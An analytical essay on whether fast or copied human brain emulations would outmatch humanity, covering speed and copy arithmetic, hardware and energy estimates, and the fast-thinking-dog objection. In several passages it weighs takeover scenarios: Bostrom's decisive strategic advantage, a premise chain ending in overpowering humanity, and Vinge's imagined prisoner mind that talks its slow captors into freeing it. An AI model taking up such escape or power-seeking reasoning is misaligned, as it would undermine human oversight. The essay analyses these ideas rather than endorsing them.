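# Whether fast or numerous human emulations would outmatch human civilization

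## The claim that faster or copied human minds would outmatch humanity

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but the idea has interested philosophers, economists and computer scientists for decades because an emulation would be software. Software runs faster on faster hardware, and anyone with a spare computer can copy it. Some writers conclude that a fast enough emulation, or a large enough number of them, would soon outmatch the rest of humanity put together. Others accept that such minds are possible but doubt that this conclusion follows.

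### What an emulation is

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation must also reproduce the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

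Researchers are a long way from emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses (the junctions between neurons) is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 neurons out of some 16,000 cells. The argument over emulations is therefore about what would follow if somebody succeeded.

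Emulations are useful to that argument because they hold cleverness fixed. Nobody knows in advance how the thinking of a machine of unfamiliar design compares with a person's, so disputes about speed get mixed up with disputes about cleverness. An emulation of a physicist is exactly as clever as the physicist. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls such an emulation an "em" and gives it the same mental habits and styles as the original human. He also assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them, apart from a limited set of tweaks. Under those assumptions, only the mind's speed and the number of copies can change.

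The "no redesign" assumption matters because emulations could be edited. Bostrom counts ease of editing among the advantages of digital minds, since an experimenter could add neurons to one region of an emulated cortex and see what happened. If that worked, the result would be more than a fast human mind, and whether it would outmatch humanity would be a separate question.

### Speed, copies and person-years

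Let k be the speed factor, which is subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) divided by calendar time. A biological brain runs at k = 1, or real time. Hanson's "kilo-em" runs at k = 1,000. Let N be the number of emulations running at once. Each of them lives k subjective years in a calendar year, so together they have

k × N person-years of thought per calendar year.

Ten emulations with a speed factor of k = 100 produce 1,000 person-years per calendar year, as do a thousand emulations running in real time. If the emulations run at different speeds, the total is the sum of their speed factors.

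| Speed factor k | Subjective time in one calendar day | Calendar time for one subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 day | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 8.8 hours |
| 10,000 | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 2,700 years | about 31 seconds |

The best-known illustrations of these figures come from the third chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is correct, since four hours at k = 10,000 is about four and a half subjective years, and a thousand subjective years at k = 1,000,000 take a little under nine hours.

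Bostrom's other example is a friend dropping a teacup. He says that to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the cup would take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This slightly overstates the time, because a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at that speed. But everything outside the computer would still seem very slow to the emulation. If a friend paused for two seconds before answering, the emulation would experience a wait of five and a half hours.

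Bostrom infers that a very fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects and talk mostly to other fast minds. It would also notice delays caused by the speed of light. Light travels roughly a million times as fast as a jet plane, so to a mind running at k = 1,000,000, a signal sent across the globe would seem to take about as long as the flight takes a passenger today.

### Three forms of superintelligence

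Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general kinds of mental work. One of the three forms he distinguishes is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a fast emulation.

A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing person or institution. A population of copies might qualify, but Bostrom says that a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short. As an example that would qualify, he imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive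 at once.

Bostrom's remaining form, quality superintelligence, is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, as humans are smarter than chimpanzees or elephants. Emulations lack this qualitative advantage because they copy human minds. This leads to a common worry that speed alone would not make up for it, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still have only a dog's kind of intelligence.

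Bostrom then distinguishes each form's direct reach, which is what a mind can do as it stands, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it could do after inventing something better than itself. He holds that all three forms have equal indirect reach, since any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. Present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, he says, if we can eventually build a superintelligence. Equal indirect reach therefore cannot show that emulations would outmatch anyone, so the claim has to rest on how soon they would develop such technology. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms would do so sooner than we could from our present position.

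It is harder to rank speed, numbers and quality of mind by what each can achieve directly. Speed helps most with tasks whose many steps must be done in order. Numbers help when people can split a task into parts and check each part separately, or when it needs many different skills and points of view. Bostrom suspects that a better kind of mind could solve some problems that ordinary minds could not, however many there were.

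*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with an internet search. One person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one of them would alone. The post suggests that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable crowd at anything, except possibly work that benefits from diverse knowledge and approaches. If so, k and N are not interchangeable, although using the product kN assumes they are.

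### The world's researchers as a yardstick

One natural way to judge how large kN would have to be to matter is to compare it with the number of people who do research for a living. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives UNESCO's latest count as 1,486 researchers per million inhabitants in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. The count is in full-time equivalents, a unit close to that of kN. UNEP's *Researchers, full-time equivalents* (2024) explains that one full-time equivalent is one person-year, so someone who spends 30% of their working time on research and development counts as 0.3.

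The world had about 8.1 billion people in 2023, which makes roughly 12 million full-time researchers. In hours alone, then:

- at k = 1,000, about 12,000 emulations would equal the research workforce of the entire world;
- at k = 10,000, about 1,200 would;
- at k = 1,000,000, twelve would.

The human total also grew by 4.4% a year between 2015 and 2023. If it has kept that pace, it is nearer 14 million in 2026, and the number of emulations needed rises in proportion. Matching the person-years of all humanity, not just its researchers, would take about 8 million emulations at k = 1,000.

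These numbers are rough. The OECD (2026) counts managers and engineers who design and oversee research projects as researchers, along with scientists, but it leaves out technicians and support staff. Researchers make up 68% of research and development personnel across the OECD and the EU, and some of the remaining staff do manual work that an emulation could not do by thinking alone.

Longer working hours, however, would reduce the number of emulations needed. UNESCO's method, as Our World in Data describes it, divides the hours people spend on research by the hours of a conventional job. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day. If they did so every day of the year, each would work about 4,400 hours per subjective year, more than twice the hours of a 2,000-hour job, and the number needed would fall from 12,000 to about 5,500.

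Whoever runs the emulations can choose whom to copy, whereas the 12 million human researchers range from brilliant to barely competent. Hanson expects most em wages to go to copies of the thousand most productive people, a group about as elite as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. Such selection raises average ability but not the maximum, since the best emulation is only as good as the best person who agreed to be scanned. These calculations don't show how much the emulations would produce in those hours.

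### What "outmatch" could mean

Writers on the subject often use one word for three rather different achievements.

Emulations might **out-think** everyone else, meaning they could beat any person or organisation at tasks of pure thought, such as proving a theorem, writing a program, or finding the flaw in a contract or a battle plan. These tasks require nothing from outside the computer.

Emulations might **out-research** everyone else, that is, advance science and technology faster than all other people combined. Such research involves laboratories, instruments, patients, prototypes and a lot of waiting.

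Or the emulations might **overpower** everyone else, meaning they could prevail against all opposition. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow this a decisive strategic advantage. Whether they could gain one depends partly on the opposition, which has factories, armies and laws, can act before the emulations are ready, and may own emulations too.

A person can believe in one of these and doubt the next, so it matters when an argument moves between them. A recent example is If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page accompanying a book about the danger from AI. The page is about AI rather than emulations, but it begins from the same two advantages. It says the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, never sleep and can copy themselves, even before any improvement in the quality of their thought. A few lines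 later it suggests that strong superiority on just one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage", and it offers the Spanish conquistadors as a precedent. The argument has by then moved from out-thinking people to overpowering them.

### The argument as a chain of premises

Laid out in full, the case for the strongest conclusion has six premises. Each has its doubters.

1. **Hardware.** Computers can run emulations at high speed, in large numbers, at a price that somebody is willing to pay. Scepticism here starts from the demands of a faithful brain model. For simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of raw processing power.

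2. **Time.** A mind of ordinary human quality gets much further in a thousand years than in one. People who bring up the fast-thinking dog deny this, or at least deny that extra time can make up for a limit on what the mind is able to grasp.

3. **Experiment.** The fast thinkers do not spend nearly all their subjective time waiting for the physical world. This is the premise that the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects, in a reply that *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group, passes on: faster thought soon hits a bottleneck in slower processes.

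4. **Copies.** Each additional mind adds enough to be worth having, even when there are already thousands. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that, to a first approximation, more scientists now add nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb or even notice most of what it already produces. Another commenter put the apparent shortage of modern geniuses down to earlier scientists having picked the low-hanging fruit. That second explanation, if correct, counts against the premise about time as well, since a fast mind faces the same picked-over tree as a crowd.

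5. **Construction.** Discoveries turn quickly into factories, power stations and more computers. Hanson denies that speed does much of the work at this stage. In his view the fact that ems can run faster than humans should not much increase economic growth. He still expects an em economy to double in size every few weeks, chiefly because factories could turn out workers as fast as they turn out other kinds of capital.

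6. **Power.** Whoever holds the lead in knowledge and production can use it to prevail over everyone else, and can do so before the others catch up. Hanson is a sceptic here too. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he doubts that a single project could quickly come to match the capacity of the whole world. If many rival groups own emulations, the em economy might dwarf the human one without any one group being able to dictate to the rest.

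The three meanings of "outmatch" depend on different premises in this chain. Out-thinking humanity requires the hardware premise and either time, for a task that is a long sequence of steps, or copies, for a task that splits into separate parts. Out-researching humanity also requires the premise about experiment. Overpowering humanity normally requires all of these and the premises about construction and power, although someone might argue that emulations could win by planning, persuasion or theft, without building much. That argument doesn't need the fifth premise but relies more on the sixth.

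Speed and copies are also partly substitutes for each other. If a thousandfold speed-up turned out to be physically impossible, enough emulations running in real time could still reach the same kN, but the argument would then depend on how well so many minds can work together. If large groups of copies mostly got in one another's way, a few very fast emulations would avoid that problem, but they would wait longest, in subjective time, for every experiment.

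## How fast and how many emulations computers could run

The hardware premise rests on how slowly brains send signals. Human nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, whereas signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that the electronic signals are between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delay were the only limit on a brain's speed, an emulation on a brain-sized computer could run at least a million times as fast as the original.

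A neuron also takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs before it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse (a spike) to the neurons it connects to. The fastest electronic circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, and Hanson supposes that a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 switches. That would take 15 billionths of a second, again about a million times faster than the neuron. He therefore thinks a million-fold speed-up is feasible, provided that energy and cooling are cheap enough for anyone to use such fast circuits.

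A processor's clock cycle takes much longer than a single operation of its fastest switch. A 1.85-gigahertz chip, for example, completes a cycle in about 0.54 billionths of a second. Using that time in Hanson's calculation reduces the speed-up from 1.3 million to about 3,700. The calculation is also based on one processor per neuron, whereas each chip in the largest brain simulation so far handled about six million neurons.

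In a separate argument about cost, Hanson says that because a brain's neurons all work at once, a computer can emulate them faster by dividing them among more processors. Doubling the speed then costs about twice as much, up to what he calls the "top cheap" speed, beyond which cost rises faster than speed. In an interview on the Jim Rutt Show, his best estimate was that most ems would run at roughly 1,000 times human speed, not a million. His book allows a factor of four either way.

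One reason for the lower figure is that faster emulations would have to be closer together to converse without noticeable delays. People don't notice a delay of about a tenth of a second or less. At k = 1,000, a subjective tenth of a second lasts 0.1 milliseconds, in which light can make a return trip to someone 15 kilometres away. At k = 1,000,000, the other person would have to be within 15 metres. Hanson expects typical speeds to fall gradually as em cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

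### The time budget for one step

Most detailed brain simulations move forward in small steps. The computer updates every neuron, passes on the spikes, and starts again. A common step is 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time, so a subjective second takes 10,000 steps. To run at speed factor k, the computer must finish each step in

0.1 ms ÷ k = 100/k microseconds.

| Speed factor k | Time for one step | Distance light covers in a step | Cycles of a 1.85 GHz chip |
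|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km | 185,000 |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km | 37,000 |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m | 1,850 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m | 185 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | 3 cm | less than one |

A message between two machines in a data centre takes about a microsecond to make a round trip. At k = 100, that takes up the whole step and leaves no time for computing. At k = 1,000, light can travel only 30 metres in one step, less than the length of a large computer hall, and at k = 1,000,000 it travels less than the width of a brain.

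This budget is too strict because it assumes that every part of the machine must receive data from every other part before any can take the next step. In a brain, signals take time to travel between distant regions. A spike needs 0.8 milliseconds to travel ten centimetres along the fastest fibres and 100 milliseconds along a fibre that carries it at one metre per second, so the computer has at least eight steps in which to deliver it.

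Programmers already use this slack. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) explains that each part of a machine can run independently for as long as the shortest delay on any connection. The shortest delay in the paper's test circuit is a single step, so the technique doesn't help there. But if an emulator kept neighbouring neurons on the same chip and put distant regions on distant chips, only the short links would need to be very fast.

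A rough calculation shows how far this helps. Suppose that the machine copies the brain's layout, enlarged m times. Signals then have m times as far to go, travel at half the speed of light (c/2) instead of the fibre's speed v, and must arrive k times sooner. They can do so as long as

k ≤ c / (2mv).

For the fastest fibres, c/2v is about 1.25 million. A hall 100 metres across is about 670 times as wide as a brain, so k can be at most about 1,900 there, while a machine 1.5 metres across could reach k = 125,000. Switches and queues would lower these limits, and slower fibres would raise them. Signal delay therefore allows Hanson's 1,000 even in a large building, but a million would need a machine hardly bigger than a head.

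Real brains fit this scheme only partly. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, divided a model brain into cubes three millimetres wide, using scans of a living person. About five in seven connections in the cortex stay inside their own cube, which suits a machine that keeps neighbours together. But each cube's remaining connections go to about 170 other cubes on average, and some cubes have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, so a few busy links can delay the entire machine. Cutting the brain into smaller pieces lets more processors share the work, but a larger share of the spikes then has to travel between pieces.

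### What one emulation would need

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain vary enormously because nobody knows how much detail a faithful model requires. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 arithmetic operations per second from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study. El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, performs about 1.7 × 10^18. It could run more than a thousand emulations in real time if the lowest estimate is right, but a single one would require hundreds of billions of El Capitans if the highest is right.

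The range is wide because the estimates depend on which neuron model is used. The simplest model treats a neuron as a leaky container that fills with incoming current, and the neuron fires when the level reaches a threshold. This takes perhaps 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley model also tracks the channels that let charged atoms through the cell membrane, which takes hundreds of operations or more than a thousand. More elaborate versions divide each neuron into compartments, because its branches do some processing of their own. Simulating individual atoms takes so much computation that present machines can simulate only a few microseconds of one channel's activity.

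At the middling levels of detail, moving data is a bigger difficulty than arithmetic. The computer must store the state of every synapse and fetch it each time it changes, and the bandwidth this requires has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak arithmetic speed has grown threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a hundredfold gain takes about 8 years in arithmetic speed, 20 in memory bandwidth and 27 in the bandwidth of links.

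A rough 2026 estimate converts all this into a number of chips and a price. Its author worked with an AI model and has disclosed that it wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. The figures therefore need checking, but the main steps are simple enough to follow.

The estimate assumes five compartments per neuron and 170 trillion synapses per brain. Updating every synapse at every time step would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or some 200,000 Nvidia H100s, a type of graphics processing unit (GPU) that AI companies use. Nearly all of that work would be wasted, because a typical neuron fires only a few times a second and most synapses receive no spike in a given step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which would cut the arithmetic by an estimated factor of 10 to 50.

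Idle synapses still take up memory. At 16 bytes each, they fill 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), or about 5 petabytes with the extra information each needs for learning. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces the 5 petabytes to 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one emulation needs roughly 40,000 H100s just to hold its brain.

The estimate's central figure is 20,000, its lowest is 10,000, and its pessimistic case is 40,000. The figures below 40,000 depend on deleting the weakest synapses, between half and nine tenths of them in the method described, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work after such pruning. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Lu and colleagues give a thousand trillion for the adult brain, which would multiply the memory needed by six.

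Other estimates are similar. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) describes simulating 10 billion neurons on 2,000 GPUs and suggests that a whole brain would need tens of thousands. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs, and he expects them to spend most of their time moving data. He was one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so his figure is not independent of theirs.

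At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, one emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. In the 2026 estimate, the world's stock of AI processors is forecast to be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of the year. Together, they could run about 2,000 emulations at once, or 1,000 without pruning.

### Trading speed for numbers

By that estimate, each emulation could run at up to five times real time. With 20,000 GPUs per emulation, each GPU simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times real time, it has 20 microseconds for each update, which leaves some time for messages. At ten times, it has only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the update itself.

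That limit applies to a fixed number of GPUs. With ten times as many, each would have a tenth of the neurons and could update them in 1.1 microseconds. The time available at k = 50 is 2 microseconds, so a speed of that order might just be possible, at ten times the hourly price. At speeds not much higher, messages between machines would take up all the available time. On these figures, Hanson's top cheap speed for an emulation on rented GPUs would be somewhere in the tens of times human speed.

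Below that speed, the relation between cost and speed depends on memory. Hanson's reasoning, as Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains it, is that an emulation running twice as fast needs twice the computing power but the same amount of memory. If memory costs a per hour and computing costs b per hour for each unit of speed, then

- an hour of running costs a + bk;
- a subjective hour costs a/k + b.

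When memory costs more than computing, running an emulation faster lowers the price of each subjective hour. On the 2026 figures, the same 20,000 GPUs can run an emulation at k = 1 or k = 5, so the price of a subjective hour falls from $40,000 at k = 1 to $8,000 at k = 5. Once computing costs more than memory, running faster barely changes the price until the emulation reaches the top cheap speed.

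Hanson used the same reasoning in 2015 to ask how slowly an em might sensibly run. His middle estimate was one ten-billionth of human speed, the speed at which memory becomes as expensive as computing. Much of the sharp contrast with 2026 probably comes from the kind of memory used. An em that slow can be stored on cheap disks, while one that runs in real time needs its synapses in fast, expensive memory beside the processors.

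A few fast emulations also need less memory than many slow ones, since one emulation at k = 1,000 needs enough memory for one brain, while a thousand emulations need enough for a thousand. Identical copies could share some memory at first, but they could share less as they learned different things and their synapses diverged.

Faster emulations would also cost more to run. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson considers running a million top researchers as emulations, each at a million times human speed. He replies that each would cost at least a million times as much as an emulation at human speed, so the plan would cost at least as much as running a trillion emulations at human speed.

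All the AI processors of 2026 would therefore yield about the same number of person-years whether they ran 2,000 emulations at k = 5 or 200 at k = 50. Either way, kN is 10,000, which is less than 0.1% of the world's research workforce.

### Measured speeds

These calculations are about machines that nobody has built. Actual brain simulations have so far been fast when small and slow when large. The first row of the table below gives Schöfmann and colleagues' result. The other rows come from Lu and colleagues, who surveyed earlier large simulations and reported their own.

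| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, 2026 | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | 22.7 times |
| Cat-scale cerebellum | 1 billion | not given | 1.3 times |
| Cortex on Japan's K computer | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 1/322 |
| Network based on a macaque brain | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 1/388 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion | not given | 1/416 |
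| Human-scale whole brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1/65 to 1/119 |

Lu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran the whole-brain model in the last line. A simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 seconds at 15 times and 119 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the slowest of these three cases. The highest firing rate produced more than four times as many spikes as the lowest but took less than twice as long to simulate, which fits the team's explanation that moving data and fetching it from memory slow the machine more than arithmetic does.

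*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a machine with 14,012 GPUs. Memory capacity determined how many neurons were placed on each GPU, and every step lasted until the slowest GPU had finished.

To manage even this, the team used the simplest kind of neuron. Schons adds that they gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and inferred the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show individual cells. The run simulated roughly five minutes of brain activity, and the result was not an emulation of the person in the scanner. The 2026 estimate assumes more synapses, more complicated neurons and a speed more than 300 times higher than this run, on a similar number of chips. Newer chips and event-driven software would have to provide the extra performance.

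Schöfmann and colleagues used four chips made by the British company Graphcore to simulate a standard test circuit that represents one square millimetre of cortex. Each chip has 1,472 cores, with a little fast memory next to each core. The simulation ran 11% faster than the record set three years earlier, in 2023, when purpose-built hardware reached about 20 times real time. Researchers in the field hope for a hundredfold speedup.

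When the team doubled the number of chips to eight, the circuit slowed to 15.6 times real time at best. The neurons needed so little arithmetic that splitting it among more chips saved less time than the extra communication added. This is a small example of what would happen to any emulation beyond its top cheap speed. The team expects larger models to gain more from extra chips because they have more arithmetic to share, but the next standard test models are at least ten times bigger and hard to fit into this kind of memory.

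### Synapses that change

Most of these simulations leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses that researchers believe underlie learning and memory. Both scenarios for which Zanichelli and colleagues work out computing needs also leave it out. Without it, spikes still travel through the network, and some models include the brief strengthening or weakening of a synapse that fades within seconds. But nothing that happens to the emulation leaves a lasting change in its synapses, so it cannot form new memories.

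If an emulation couldn't form lasting memories, the case for speed would fail. A person with severe amnesia who lived for a thousand years wouldn't get a thousand years' worth of work done. The emulation could keep notes, and it might do well enough on a task of a few minutes, but it could never get better at reading its notes or learn a new branch of mathematics. Counting kN in person-years therefore assumes that emulations can learn.

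Adding plasticity means giving every synapse a rule for changing. The best-known rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Zanichelli and colleagues note that this simple rule misses effects that depend on how often neurons fire or whether they fire in bursts. More advanced models track the calcium flowing into the synapse. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new connections and drop old ones, so the program has to change the wiring diagram as it runs.

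Computers could handle the addition. The 2026 estimate allows for about twice the memory per synapse and two or three times the arithmetic, since the slow processes need updating at most once a second. Nobody knows the right rules, which is a bigger problem than the extra computing. Researchers can image synapses in full detail only in dead tissue, so they cannot watch the same ones change over a week in a living brain. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might talk like its original on the first day and gradually become confused over the following months.

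A slow computer makes such errors hard to find. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, one day of a brain's life would take two to four months to simulate, and a year would take at least 65 years. Schöfmann and colleagues can simulate a day of their small circuit in about an hour, and they suggest using that speed to study networks whose synapses change. Researchers will probably need to run a whole brain at close to real time before they can tell whether they have emulated learning correctly.

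### Specialised chips and smaller brain models

GPUs were a convenient choice here, but hardware better suited to the purpose already exists. Neuromorphic chips have circuits laid out like networks of neurons and transmit signals only when a neuron spikes. The largest system that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, but 1,300 to match the number of synapses.

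Such chips get their efficiency by restricting the model, and Schöfmann and colleagues list the drawbacks. Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth limit how precisely a synapse can store its strength. SpiNNaker, a British design, was meant for steps of one millisecond. When it had to use steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it at first ran the test circuit 20 times slower than real time. BrainScaleS-2, which uses analogue circuits, would need more than 2,000 chips for that one square millimetre of cortex. The Graphcore chips are more flexible, but at the density the team achieved, it would take over two million of them to hold 170 trillion synapses.

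These are limits of particular products. A company with a working emulation to sell would have every reason to design chips around it. Once researchers knew which details mattered, the designers could drop the flexibility that present chips keep for experiments. I see no obstacle in principle, but engineers would have to improve the chips by several orders of magnitude. The restrictions that make a chip fast might also exclude the mechanism that learning requires.

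Smaller brain models would help more, if they worked. At the bottom of the 2008 range, 10^15 operations per second, about 15 H100s could do the arithmetic for an emulation in real time. But the lowest storage figure in the same range is 5 × 10^15 bits, or 625 terabytes, which would still fill the memory of nearly 8,000 H100s. Running an emulation on far fewer chips therefore requires a way to store a brain in much less space, as well as simpler equations.

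Engineers might use distillation, training a compact artificial network to reproduce what an emulation does, as AI companies train small language models to imitate large ones. They would first need a full emulation to generate the training examples. A few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy to copy, but to capture how a person's beliefs and skills develop over years, they might have to run the full emulation for that long.

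A network trained only on someone's outward behaviour would be a simulation rather than an emulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, like the language model trained on a diary, though with far better data. Training it on the activity inside each brain region would bring it closer to an emulation. Either way, its makers could no longer assume it was exactly as clever as the original, and would have to test it.

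### First emulations and mature ones

On 2026 hardware, the first emulations would run at about human speed or well below it, and each would occupy a data centre. They would be far too few and too expensive to do more total hours of thinking than the world's researchers.

Schons expects the first emulation within the next few decades. How fast and numerous emulations are at first will depend on which technology is ready last. Between 2004 and 2024, the memory of a leading supercomputer grew about 540-fold, from 10 terabytes in Japan's Earth Simulator to 5.4 petabytes in El Capitan, which is roughly enough for one emulation that can learn. After another twenty years of growth at that rate, a single machine could hold about 500. If computing power is ready last, the first emulations will be slow and rare. If scanning or working out the rules of learning takes longer, computers may by then have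 capacity to spare, and the first successful emulation could be copied many times within a short period.

For mature emulations on hardware designed for them, energy is a better guide than the number of GPUs. Schöfmann and colleagues measured about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to one receiving neuron. If each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses carries one spike a second, a real-time emulation draws 2.2 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. Energy use scales with the number of spikes, so a kN of 12 million, equal to the number of researchers in the world in 2023, would take about 27 terawatts however it was divided between speed and copies. That is more than seven times the world's average electricity output.

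However, efficiency has improved quickly. On the same test circuit, the energy per delivered spike has fallen about 750-fold since a run on ordinary processors in 2018, although the two measurements cover different parts of the machine. Another gain of that size would bring the 27 terawatts down to 36 gigawatts, the output of a few dozen large power stations. Physics allows a further gain of more than a hundredfold, since the brain already runs at that efficiency. It is therefore reasonable to expect a mature technology to produce millions of person-years of emulated thought per year, and to reach Hanson's k of about 1,000. Signal delays permit that value, and it would take 20 kilowatts per emulation at the brain's efficiency.

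A speed factor of a million is much harder to defend. At the brain's efficiency, the emulation would need 20 megawatts, and if it had to keep pace with the fastest nerve fibres, all that power would have to go into a machine about the size of a brain. The heat produced per litre would be more than a hundred times that in a nuclear reactor core. The machine could be larger if it only had to match slower fibres, and chips might one day use less energy than neurons do, but Hanson's estimate depends mostly on his proviso about cheap cooling.

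## Whether more thinking time makes up for thinking no better

Running an emulation faster would give it more time to think, but with the same mind. How much it could achieve would depend on how much intellectual achievement comes from having enough time, and how much requires an ability that more time cannot provide.

### The fast-thinking dog

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave this doubt its best-known form. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He distinguished minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are better in kind, but he thought the merely faster ones could still be dangerous. He also asked readers to imagine being locked up by people who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt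 that, within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could give his captors helpful advice that would also set him free.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the dog. He says that speeding it up is unlikely to make it play chess, so speed alone does not bring intelligence. He adds that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed might not replace. Walsh is arguing against the idea of AI that improves itself exponentially, and his remark about training doesn't apply to emulations. An emulation of a physicist already has a physicist's training, and at k = 1,000 it would gain another ten years of experience in less than four days.

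His main point does carry over. Let S(t) be the set of problems that a mind can solve within t subjective years, using whatever notes and tools it can make. The set grows with t but may eventually stop growing. A mind sped up k times reaches S(kT) after T calendar years, so speed can't help it solve a problem that lies outside S(t) for every t. Chess seems to be such a problem for dogs, and there may be such problems for us.

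An emulation has the same ceiling as the people it competes with, so the ceiling alone would not stop it from getting ahead of them. Similarly, a dog that will never learn chess might still get ahead of other dogs at whatever dogs can learn. The emulation would gain little from extra thinking time only if S(t) almost stopped growing after the length of one human career.

The ceiling matters more for whether the emulation could go on to build a better mind. Bostrom's claim that fast minds have the same indirect reach as better ones assumes that a fast human mind can eventually work out how to do this. If that problem lies outside S(t), the emulation will never be more than a fast human.

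### A society that speeds up as a whole

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual society whose computers get faster, so that the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up by the same factor. The inhabitants would notice no difference, except that the world outside would seem to slow down. Hutter concludes that an explosion in speed is not necessarily an explosion in intelligence.

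He is right about how it would look from inside. But whether the virtual society would outmatch human civilization depends on how it compares with the people outside, who would see it do a thousand years of work in one year. It could pull far ahead of them even if none of its members ever had an idea that an ordinary human couldn't have.

Hutter also considers a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not, as would happen to a fast emulation that depends on news from outside. It gets less information in each subjective hour and has longer to think about each piece, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much a mind can do with a fixed amount of information, so that extra thinking time would eventually stop helping. He finds this limit much less clear than the opposite one, on how much information a slow mind can use.

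### How good the analogy is

A dog with a thousand years to think would still have no writing, mathematics or library, and no language for passing a discovery to another dog. Whatever it learned would have to fit in its own head, and most of its years would probably resemble one another. An emulated scientist would start with language, writing, mathematics and libraries, and could put a proof aside and resume it fifty years later. The dog example therefore combines two differences from humans, in the quality of the brain and in the tools for thinking, and an emulation would have neither.

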